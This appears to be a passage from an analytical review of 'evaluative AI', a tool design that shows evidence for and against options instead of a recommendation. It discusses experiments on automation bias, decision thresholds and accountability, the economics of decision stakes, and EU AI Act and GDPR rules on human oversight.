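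Benk and Miller tested these ideas with word puzzles. Participants saw sixteen words, judged whether a particular theme was present and, if they thought it was, picked out the words that supported it. Some words misleadingly seemed to fit a theme. The AI's output came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, and the researchers set it up to be right 70% of the time.

The 290 participants, all based in the UK, worked in one of five groups:

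- people without AI
- people who saw a yes-or-no recommendation
- people who saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was
- people who saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations
- people who explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, as measured by Brier scores. But people given only evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, about two-thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds taken by those given a plain recommendation.

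Thresholds were also significantly lower, in the statistical sense, among people given recommendations than among people with no AI: 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explained one. With evidence alone, the threshold was 0.09 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. People given plain or explained recommendations also lowered their thresholds between the practice and test puzzles, while people with evidence alone or no AI did not.

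Letting people examine the alternatives after seeing the tool's answer did not cancel the answer's effect. Their thresholds were 0.21 below those of people without AI, almost the same as with a plain recommendation. This is the most direct support in the three experiments for leaving the recommendation out, at least where the aim is to keep people's own standards of evidence unchanged.

But those standards may not have been good ones. A threshold of zero means that a person misses true themes and accepts false ones at equal rates. The baseline in the statistical model was 1.16, which is very cautious. At that threshold, a person with a sensitivity of 1 would accept only 25% of true themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering it by 0.34, as explained recommendations did, would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. Where missing a true theme is worse than accepting a false one, the "hidden bias" in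 the paper's title could be an improvement.

The gap between evidence and plain recommendations is also small, at 0.10, about the same as the non-significant gap between evidence and no AI. Even if one group differs significantly from people without AI and another does not, that doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other. The gap between evidence and explained recommendations is larger, at 0.25. If that larger gap holds up in other tasks, it would be a serious problem for conventional explainable AI, because explanations are supposed to make people more critical of a recommendation.

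Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the bias as novices, which goes further than their results. Their participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about the task. Greater knowledge predicted higher sensitivity but not a different threshold, so knowledgeable people were on average about as cautious as others. This does not by itself show that recommendations shifted their thresholds by the same amount, which would require comparing the effect on people with more and less knowledge. Benk and Miller list experiments with experts as future work.

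### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | House prices | Incomes | Word puzzles |
| Possible answers | Three | Two, with a probability | Two |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 | 20, half of them practice |
| Plain or standard recommendation | A price band, with its evidence | A percentage | Yes or no |
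| Evidence in the evaluative version | For all options at once | On request | Open to exploration |
| Group without AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on accuracy compared with recommendations | Small improvement | No significant improvement | No significant difference |

The number of possible answers may matter most. When there are only two options, the weight of evidence for one is the weight for the other with its sign reversed, so a fact that makes a high income more probable makes a low income less probable. A person who sees the evidence for and against one option therefore has all the model's evidence about the other. This isn't true with three house prices, because evidence against "medium" could favour either "low" or "high".

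Accuracy improved only in the experiment with three options. This fits the explanation but hardly proves it. Le and colleagues expected a task with more options to be even more informative. Miller's example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses would test the format more fairly than a yes-or-no question. It would also be more demanding, because a person would have more evidence to read and be more likely to leave the right option unopened.

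The form of the recommendation also matters. In the house-price experiment, the model recommended a price without a probability. People could see that the model was uncertain from the evidence for all three prices, but not from the recommendation alone. In Kornowicz's study, the recommendation was a probability. Participants could tell from a recommendation of 55% that the model was uncertain, and they could enter the same number as their answer. Evidence was less useful there, and turning a list of twenty facts into a good percentage is hard for people untrained in statistics.

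The model's error rate could also have favoured evidence in the house-price experiment. When half the recommendations are wrong, people benefit from following fewer of them. But this can't fully explain the result, because the explanation-only group followed fewer wrong predictions and still had no better Brier scores than the recommendation group. People gained only when they could reject wrong predictions without also rejecting too many right ones. The AI in the word-puzzle experiment was wrong 30% of the time, so people had less to gain by disagreeing with it.

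The results on time were probably mixed because the experiments displayed the evidence differently. The house-price experiment put all the evidence on the screen, and people spent about 18 minutes on the task whichever version they had. In the word-puzzle experiment, people had to explore the evidence, which took longer. Letting people choose what to examine, as Miller prefers, may therefore take more time than a fixed display.

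People also have less reason to examine evidence that they can't check. Participants in the 2026 fact-checking study could check the AI's verdicts against source documents. Participants estimating incomes could read that someone's age or occupation raised the model's estimate, but they couldn't check whether the model was right about that. By reading more carefully, they would have learned more about the model but little more about the person, so it may have been sensible to skim.

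None of the three experiments tested Miller's whole proposal. He also wants a tool to narrow the options, as when the software puts three of seven diagnoses in bold. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment by Cresswell and colleagues that tested only this part. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of likely answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. People classified images more accurately when they saw such a set. A shortlist might therefore help even where lists of pros and cons don't, and it takes much less time to read.

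### Work with clinicians

A doctor differs from these participants in knowledge and in what she stands to lose. None of the three experiments varied the stakes, made some participants accountable for their decisions, or compared people who decide often with people who decide rarely, so their results can't show whether evaluative AI works better under Miller's conditions than outside them.

Expertise may also change which error is more common. Le and colleagues cite two studies with radiologists, from 2021 and 2022, in which experts who formed their own view before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. In the house-price experiment, evidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance compared with recommendations. That was a net benefit for people who had been following the model too much, but evaluative AI could make matters worse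 for doctors who already tend to ignore good advice.

More recent research supports some caution about applying results from lay people to doctors. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes two experiments, published in *Nature Medicine*, that tested AI explanations for diagnosing skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that the benefits and risks of explanations depended on the user's expertise. The research compared ways of explaining AI output, so it doesn't establish whether doctors would do better with evidence for several diagnoses and no recommendation.

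Le's skin cancer study makes that comparison more directly. In the procedure set out in *Domain 2*, participants first describe their role and their experience of diagnosing skin cancer. They then diagnose lesions with both kinds of tool, rate which is better on a scale from −5 to 5, and discuss their reasoning in an interview.

The two tools look similar, and in both the user finishes by assigning a likelihood to each of seven diagnoses. The evaluative tool shows the evidence for and against a diagnosis only when the user selects it, and *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid* tells users that they need not open all seven. The other tool names a diagnosis, but *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid* tells users that it too shows evidence on both sides. This makes it a stronger competitor than a tool that shows only the evidence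 for its answer. If doctors preferred the evaluative tool, the reason could not simply be that it showed them evidence against a diagnosis.

The evidence itself could cause problems. Two of the tool's seven visual features are named "irregular pigmentation" and a third is named "dark irregular pigmentation", so a doctor might reasonably wonder whether these are three findings or one finding counted three times. Another feature is "lines (hair)", the kind of evidence that Le and colleagues said a clinician should disregard. The interview covers such problems with questions about what participants thought of the evidence and whether they used anything they had noticed in the image themselves.

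This study design suits questions about how people reason and what they find useful, but it is less suited to measuring error rates. Participants' preferences are a poor substitute for that measurement. In the 2021 test of cognitive forcing, participants tended to dislike the interfaces that best protected them from wrong advice.

Miller has also worked with clinicians to design two diagnosis tools based on how people make sense of a situation. In an undated abstract for a Queensland health service, he reports that clinicians valued how the tools supported collaborative thinking and fit familiar ways of making clinical decisions. They also saw a risk of "gaming the system". For example, a doctor who has already decided could open only her preferred diagnosis and copy the supporting evidence into the patient's notes, which would make her decision look more carefully considered than it was.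 Miller describes a larger controlled study with clinicians from the International Dermatology Society as under way.

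## How high the stakes must be

Miller recommends evaluative AI for "medium- and high-stakes decisions" but doesn't say where medium begins. The stakes depend on how large a loss would be, whether it can be reversed and who bears it. They can also differ between the two ways of getting a decision wrong. A patient may die if a doctor mistakes a melanoma for a mole, while removing a harmless mole leaves the patient with a small scar and a medical bill.

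Stakes differ from difficulty, which is how much skill or effort a right answer takes, and from uncertainty, which is how far the evidence leaves the answer open. Checking a patient's blood group before a transfusion is easy and usually leaves little doubt, but a mistake can kill. Guessing which of two films a friend will prefer can be hard, but a wrong guess spoils one evening at most. Difficulty and uncertainty affect how much a tool's evidence could help, while the stakes affect how much that help is worth.

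### How the law grades stakes

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice among the listed areas. The duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

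The criteria for extending the list come close to measuring stakes, although the list itself doesn't. Under the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must consider how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect. It must also consider whether those people can opt out, whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system, and how easy the outcome is to reverse. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The criteria also include the system's benefits and whether a person can override it, so the legal grade depends on more than stakes.

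A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One of the four grounds for exemption is that the system only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. A company selling evaluative AI might think this describes its product, which lays out evidence and leaves the assessment to a person.

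Evaluative AI used in hiring seems likely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, even though it makes no recommendation. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a tool that organises the information in CVs can be exempt, but a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* makes the same point about tools that materially influence employment decisions. Evaluative AI does more than organise a CV, because it grades how strongly each fact counts for or against the applicant. A company that claims this evidence improves its decisions would struggle to argue that the evidence doesn't materially influence them.

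The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and producing evidence for and against hiring a named applicant seems to fit that definition. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, call for a narrow reading of all four grounds for the exemption. The draft is non-binding, and its details may change. Even a company that qualifies must document its reasoning and register the system, a duty that the European Union simplified in 2026 but kept. The exemption applies only to the Annex III list, so a skin cancer tool that is high-risk as a medical device doesn't qualify.

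Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, as they stood in 2025, had four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 defined federal agencies' AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Because this definition depends on the AI's role as well as the stakes, an agency might argue that a tool falls outside it because the tool's evidence was only one of many things staff considered, however much the citizen stood to lose.

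Canada's middle levels are the nearest equivalent to Miller's "medium". The EU grade is less useful for applying his condition because it covers whole categories of use. For example, an overdraft and a mortgage both involve creditworthiness, but an applicant usually has far more to lose with the mortgage. A designer can learn from a high-risk label that mistakes matter, but not whether evidence would prevent more of them than a recommendation would.

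### What the extra time has to buy

Weighing evidence usually takes longer than reading a recommendation. The extra time pays for itself if

loss per error × reduction in error rate > cost of the added time

Suppose evidence adds 20 seconds to a decision, about the gap Benk and Miller measured between evidence alone and a plain recommendation. If the person's time costs $60 an hour, the extra time costs 33 cents. Dividing 33 cents by the loss per error gives the smallest reduction in the error rate that would justify the extra time. These figures are illustrative.

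| Loss from one error | Reduction needed, in percentage points | Errors the evidence must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 33 | 1 in 3 decisions |
| $50 | 0.7 | 1 in 150 decisions |
| $5,000 | 0.007 | 1 in 15,000 decisions |
| $50,000 | 0.0007 | 1 in 150,000 decisions |

The same calculation can show how high the stakes must be. If evidence prevents one error in every 100 decisions, it pays whenever an error costs more than $33, or more than $333 if it prevents one in every 1,000. Many ordinary business decisions would meet that threshold, so "medium" stakes could be modest.

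All of this assumes that evidence makes people more accurate, and the experiments provide little support for that. Only the house-price study found an improvement over recommendations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) also cites a large meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI support did not significantly improve people's decisions. If the reduction in errors is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero however high the stakes are.

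The effect of showing evidence could also be negative. If it causes one extra error in every 1,000 decisions and each error costs $50,000, the average loss is $50 per decision, or 150 times the cost of the time. High stakes make the cost of the time small by comparison, but they also magnify the tool's effect, whether good or bad. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to expect evidence to work better than a recommendation.

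When errors are very serious, even tiny differences in how often they occur matter, and current experiments are too small to detect such differences. Benk and Miller's participants made fewer than 6,000 judgements between them, too few to reveal a decrease or increase of one error in 150,000. Miller's confidence about high-stakes decisions therefore has to rest on his account of how experts reason.

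### When only the kind of error changes

Even when evidence doesn't change people's accuracy, it can be worth the extra 20 seconds if their errors become less harmful. Benk and Miller measured a 0.19 drop in threshold with a plain recommendation. Whether that drop does any harm depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

For a person with sensitivity d′ and threshold c, the standard model gives

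hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false positive rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion, the reverse of Z. As an illustration, take a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0. The hit rate is Φ(−0.25), or 40%, and the false positive rate is Φ(−1.75), or 4.0%. If a recommendation lowers the threshold to 0.81, the rates become Φ(−0.06), or 48%, and Φ(−1.56), or 5.9%.

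Among 1,000 true matches and 1,000 false ones, a person using the lower threshold finds about 75 more of the true matches and accepts about 19 more of the false ones. The lower threshold does more harm than good only if accepting a false match is more than about four times (75/19) as harmful as missing a true one.

If a false positive costs $10,000 and a miss costs $1,000, keeping the threshold at 1.0 saves about $59 per decision on average, far more than the 33 cents of extra time. If the two costs are swapped, it loses about $364 per decision. The total amount at stake is the same in both cases and the time is almost irrelevant, so the difference comes from which error is worse.

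The break-even ratio also depends on how common true cases are. If only one case in ten is true, lowering the threshold is an improvement when a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false positive. A missed melanoma is surely that much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If one in ten of the lesions a doctor sees were melanomas, the "hidden bias" would help her patients, and a tool that kept her threshold where it was would harm them. If only one in 100 of a forensic analyst's files contained a true match, lowering the threshold would be an improvement only if missing a suspect was about 26 times as bad as accusing an innocent person, which few people would accept for most crimes.

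For high-stakes oversight, Benk and Miller recommend designs that keep people's thresholds stable and independent, but they warn that a high threshold might delay critical interventions. When people are too cautious, a designer could do more good by giving them feedback on their misses or plainly explaining the consequences of each error.

The illustration also slightly favours evaluative AI, because it leaves out the small, non-significant drop in threshold with evidence alone. If that drop were real, it would remove roughly half the difference.

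### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Even when an error would be very serious, evidence is useful only if it could change the person's decision. Guo and colleagues apply this principle by valuing an explanation according to how much it improves the expected result of a particular decision. Anyone using their method must first specify how good or bad each outcome would be.

Their example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy scores ε, a fixed value between 0 and 1. The expected score of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so the physician should order one whenever that probability exceeds ε. A low ε means that leaving a possible disease uninvestigated is a poor outcome compared with finding it.

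Suppose 20% of patients have the disease, and a certain finding appears in 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The finding raises the probability of disease to 43%, and its absence lowers it to 11%. If ε is 0.3, the physician should biopsy only the patients with the finding, and knowing who has it raises her average score from 0.300 to 0.336. If ε is 0.05, even 11% is high enough to biopsy, so she should biopsy everyone and the finding doesn't help her. It also doesn't help if ε is 0.5, because she should then biopsy nobody.

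Very high stakes can make evidence useless. If missing a disease is so much worse than an unnecessary biopsy that no likely finding would stop a physician from ordering the biopsy, she gains nothing by studying the pros and cons. She needs them most when the decision is close, given how harmful each error would be.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computes it from facts and a prediction that she already has. Such a reasoner would know how often each finding goes with each disease, so she wouldn't need weights of evidence either. A real physician doesn't know this, and an explanation is valuable to the extent that it helps her use information she would otherwise have missed. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues calculated that, with ε set at 0.5, perfect use of the information would raise the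 score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. No explanation could add more than that for a physician who already did as well as someone relying on the base rate alone.

Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows that people's existing ability matters a lot. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations.

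In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already used in their own judgements, and they barely helped. One version explained both possible answers, as Miller's format does, but also showed participants the AI's prediction. It changed accuracy by 0 points for books and −2 points for beers. Raising the stakes by paying participants more for correct answers would not have added information to those explanations.

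Both reanalyses score decisions by accuracy, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. When people can't agree on how bad each error is, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of an explanation under a range of possible weightings and looking at the worst case. A hospital could check this way whether a tool would be worth having for doctors who differ widely in how much they mind unnecessary biopsies.

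### Whether people try harder when more is at stake

Miller expects experts facing serious consequences to engage with evidence more than online volunteers do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using the maze studies that *AI Watchdog* later cited. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by getting it right. By this account, few people send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss because a good reply is worth the effort.

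In the fourth of their five studies, 114 participants looked for the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong one. Half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

People followed wrong suggestions less often when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the statistical model, the estimated effect of higher pay was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), while that of highlighting the path was 2.47. Making the AI's mistakes easier to see therefore seems to have helped more than raising the pay fiftyfold. But people can see at once that a highlighted path goes through a wall, and a doctor can rarely see so clearly that a list of evidence for melanoma is wrong.

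The result supports the general idea that people make more effort when they have more to gain, but it offers only indirect support for Miller's claim. Every participant saw a recommendation, so the study can't show whether higher stakes would make people open evidence for options they had not considered. The researchers also had each person work at both rates because people tend to judge money against a reference point. Participants may have responded more to the contrast between 1 cent and 50 cents than to the amount itself, and a doctor with a serious case has no trivial version of it for comparison.

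Participants in Kornowicz's income study engaged only superficially with the evidence, even though they could earn well over 50 cents per judgement, which is another reason for caution. The two results are compatible if pay encourages people to check only what they can, such as a path through a maze.

### What goes wrong at low stakes

When a mistake would do little harm, people have good reason not to bother with the evidence. If they don't, they can still accept a recommendation-driven tool's answer and be right as often as the AI is, but with evaluative AI they end up deciding alone. If the AI would be right 85% of the time and the person 75%, the person using evaluative AI loses the ten percentage points of accuracy they would have gained by accepting a recommendation.

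Reading only part of the evidence can be worse than reading none. A person in a hurry will probably look at the evidence for the option she already favours, find some support and stop. She may become more confident in a wrong answer, like the doctor who saw the evidence for basal cell carcinoma and never looked at the evidence for melanoma.

A conscientious person who weighs the evidence for a low-stakes decision can waste effort. Suppose an office worker uses evaluative AI to choose between two standard replies to a customer, and the wrong one costs the company a dollar in follow-up work. If reading the evidence takes 20 seconds, it has to prevent an error in one of every three decisions to pay for itself. A worker who gets nine out of ten right on her own makes too few errors for that, and she repeats the waste with every customer. A recommendation she can glance at, or no tool at all,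 would serve her better.

The same neglect can occur when the stakes are high for someone else. Suppose an insurance employee's wrong decisions cost claimants $5,000 each but cost her an average of $10 in complaints and corrections. If studying the evidence would prevent one error in every 100 decisions, it is worth $50 per decision to claimants and 10 cents to her. If she puts the cost of her effort at 33 cents per decision, she will not study the evidence, even though the benefit to claimants is about 150 times that cost. Larger losses for claimants would not change her decision unless she bore more of the consequences herself.

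## What it takes for a human to be accountable

An insurer could make its employee care about claimants' losses by holding her accountable for her decisions. If a supervisor regularly asked her to explain refused claims, and poor explanations hurt her prospects, she would have more reason to study the evidence. But this works only if she is actually accountable, and an organisation can call people accountable when they aren't.

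### Authority, reasons and consequences

An accountable person needs authority, including the power to choose another option, ask for more information or put the decision off. She also has a duty to explain her choice to someone with a right to ask, such as a patient, a supervisor or a court. The consequences she faces may be formal, such as losing a licence, or informal, such as losing colleagues' respect.

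Accountability differs from legal liability, which is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for a surgeon's mistake even if its managers had no part in deciding to operate. Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, which means having helped cause the outcome. A technician who swaps two tissue samples may cause a needless operation, but deciding to operate was someone else's job. Being "in the loop" means even less, since it requires only that a person perform some step in the process.

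A surgeon who uses AI to help decide whether to remove a tumour can decline to operate, has to explain her advice to the patient, and may face an inquiry if the operation goes wrong. She is accountable whether the tool gives her evidence or a recommendation.

A benefits caseworker sees a fraud score and a button labelled "confirm". Her name goes on the letter that stops a family's payments, and the family will complain about her. She is in the loop and helps to cause the outcome, but she isn't accountable for it, because she can't reject the score and the only reason she can give for stopping the payments is that the score was high.

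Suppose a manager signs 200 dismissals that software has prepared. He could strike out any name, and the company could discipline him for a wrongful dismissal. But he can't give reasons for any of them, because he hasn't read the files. How much of that is his fault depends on whether he had time to read them.

All of these people face consequences, which are the easiest part of accountability for an organisation to impose. To grant authority, it has to give up some control, and giving reasons takes staff time. Evaluative AI could help the surgeon, and it could help the manager if he opened the files. It can't help the caseworker, because she has no power to act on what she learns.

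In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 participants in a position like the caseworker's. Participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. No action could prevent a crash in the last situation, so everyone saw at least one failure before rating how responsible they felt.

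People with only one action to choose from felt less responsible than people in any other group. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Those with a single action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that rejection was rare because it couldn't resolve the situation, which made it a "pseudo-choice".

This is mildly encouraging for Miller's idea of narrowing seven diagnoses to three, since people seem to keep their sense of responsibility as long as they have a real choice. But the experiment measured feelings about a simulated drone, and a caseworker may feel terrible about a decision she had no power to change without being accountable for it.

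### The argument from reasons

Accountability provides an argument for evaluative AI that doesn't depend on better accuracy:

1. An accountable person needs reasons of her own for a decision.
2. A recommendation supplies a conclusion, while evidence supplies reasons.
3. Evidence therefore suits an accountable person better than a recommendation does.

Reasons are a person's own if they actually led her to the decision and she can defend them under questioning. She most needs reasons of her own when someone asks about the merits of the case. If a patient asks why he needs surgery and the surgeon answers that the software advised it, she hasn't explained what about his tumour calls for surgery.

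*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that people also have a duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions. Someone who follows a machine without checking readily available evidence may simply be negligent, but someone who knowingly follows the machine against the evidence has treated it as a higher authority. The paper argues that this deference interferes with the person's autonomy and their duty to judge for themselves.

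However, experts often defer to instruments. A surgeon who relies on a blood test may be unable to explain the chemistry, and nobody thinks she has neglected her duty. Her reason for acting is that a reliable test came back positive. If an AI tool had an equally good record with similar patients, its recommendation could be the same kind of reason. She would most need other reasons when the tool's record is poor or unknown, or when the decision depends partly on values, such as how much risk a patient will accept for the chance of a longer life.

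The contrast between conclusions and reasons is also too sharp. A recommendation with an explanation gives reasons, though usually for only one side. And using evidence still requires some deference. When a tool grades bleeding as "substantial" evidence for basal cell carcinoma, the doctor can check that the lesion bleeds, but she has to trust the grade unless she knows how often each kind of lesion bleeds. She defers to the tool on several small points instead of one large one, which is still an improvement because she can reject one point and keep the rest.

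Accountable people still need evidence on both sides that they can check. A tool doesn't have to withhold its recommendation to provide this, since showing the evidence alongside a recommendation gives people just as many reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues, for instance, discuss ways to add "epistemic friction" to recommendations, including software that prompts people to reflect on their decisions.

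### Reasons found after the decision

The risk of "gaming the system" that clinicians saw in Miller's diagnosis tools is a weakness in this argument, and it exists outside medicine too. A recruiter who wants to reject an applicant because of his accent could fill his file with the tool's evidence against hiring him. If the tool had recommended him, she would at least have had to explain why she disagreed. With evaluative AI, her stated reasons may look so sensible that nobody asks whether they were her real ones.

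A fuller record would make this harder. For the patient with the bleeding lesion, it could include:

- the diagnoses the doctor examined in the tool, and those she left unopened
- the strongest evidence against her chosen diagnosis, and why she discounted it
- her reasons for rejecting the most plausible alternative
- anything she knew that the tool didn't, such as how the lesion felt to the touch.

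Software can log which diagnoses a doctor opened in the tool. If she opened only basal cell carcinoma, a reviewer will know that she never saw the tool's evidence for melanoma, even if her notes look thorough. Recording which facts the tool lacked protects a doctor who had good reason to depart from its evidence, and shows the tool's developers what they should add.

People can still game such a record. A doctor can click on every diagnosis without reading anything, and anyone can have a language model write a convincing paragraph about each rejected option in seconds. Reviewers may learn more from comparing many records than from reading one closely. If a recruiter cites career breaks when she rejects women but overlooks them in men, each file may look reasonable, and a reviewer will see the bias only by comparing many files.

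The record also takes time to write, and a long form for every minor decision would encourage people to paste in standard phrases. An organisation could require the full record for serious or disputed cases and rely on the automatic log for the rest.

### Whether accountability makes people check the machine

People can follow a machine too readily even when they know it makes mistakes and have something better to check it against. In *Automation*, Skitka reports a study for NASA in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. Half had an automated monitor that was right 94% of the time. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

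On six occasions the monitor failed to report an event. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.4 of these events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions the monitor gave an instruction that conflicted with the students' instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.9 times. The monitor was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events and those without it to 84.

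In a flight simulation reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is the classic result in favour of accountability, but people in the simulation had reliable instruments to check.

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But this doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because a careful pilot may both feel more accountable and check more often.

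*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a small experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%. That difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable, which suggests accountability may matter most when the machine is often wrong.

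Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little to make them check an AI's output. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants using an AI dashboard. Those who read about their responsibility for the decision did not check the system's output more than a control group. Those who read about possible system errors did, because a warning about errors gives people a specific reason to look again. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. A statement about responsibility may add little to what people already assume, and it is a weak substitute for a supervisor who will ask questions.

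These mixed results fit the wider research on accountability. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

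When people know what their audience wants to hear, it is easiest to say it. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information their audience would find acceptable over the most accurate information. People who have already committed to a position may defend it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, note that accountability sometimes makes people take contrary evidence more seriously, and sometimes makes them defensive and more attached to a failing course of action. A doctor should therefore record her doubts and alternatives before she settles on a diagnosis.

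People who don't know what their audience thinks have to anticipate objections from every side, and evidence against each option helps them do that. A recommendation could get in the way. If a hospital has bought a diagnostic tool and expects its staff to use it, a doctor may guess that agreeing with the tool's recommendation is safest. The recommendation then affects her much as an audience whose views she knows would. This seems to me a better reason for withholding it from accountable people than the argument from reasons.

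Testing this idea requires an experiment that varies both whether participants are accountable and whether they get evidence or recommendations. The experiments described here varied accountability but didn't compare evidence with recommendations. More recent work leaves the question open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes only that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies accountability for an AI tool's forecasting errors, but it isn't due to finish until December 2027.

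Accountability might also change which advice people follow. In one experiment in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after a major scandal over public authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. Fear of similar criticism may have made the civil servants more careful, but they also differed from the earlier participants in training and experience. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a more direct test in which only a randomly chosen group is made accountable before deciding.

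### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance when the person explicitly consents. EU data protection regulators say in their guidance that an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having a caseworker click "confirm", because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

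In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even when someone else makes the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

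The ruling could matter for evaluative AI. A display of evidence for and against a loan looks less like a decision than a score does, and a loan officer who weighs it against other information may not draw strongly on it. But if officers nearly always choose the option the displayed evidence favors, a court could reasonably treat the display as a score. The company would need to know how often its officers decide against the tool's evidence, which is another reason to keep a record.

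Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

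Article 14 therefore covers much of what an accountable person needs to be able to do, but it doesn't guarantee that she will do it. A system can have a clear display and a working override, and the manager can still sign 200 dismissals without reading them. Evaluative AI could help a company meet the duty, since evidence against each option gives people something to check. But the Act doesn't require that format, and a system that makes recommendations and has a good override could also comply.

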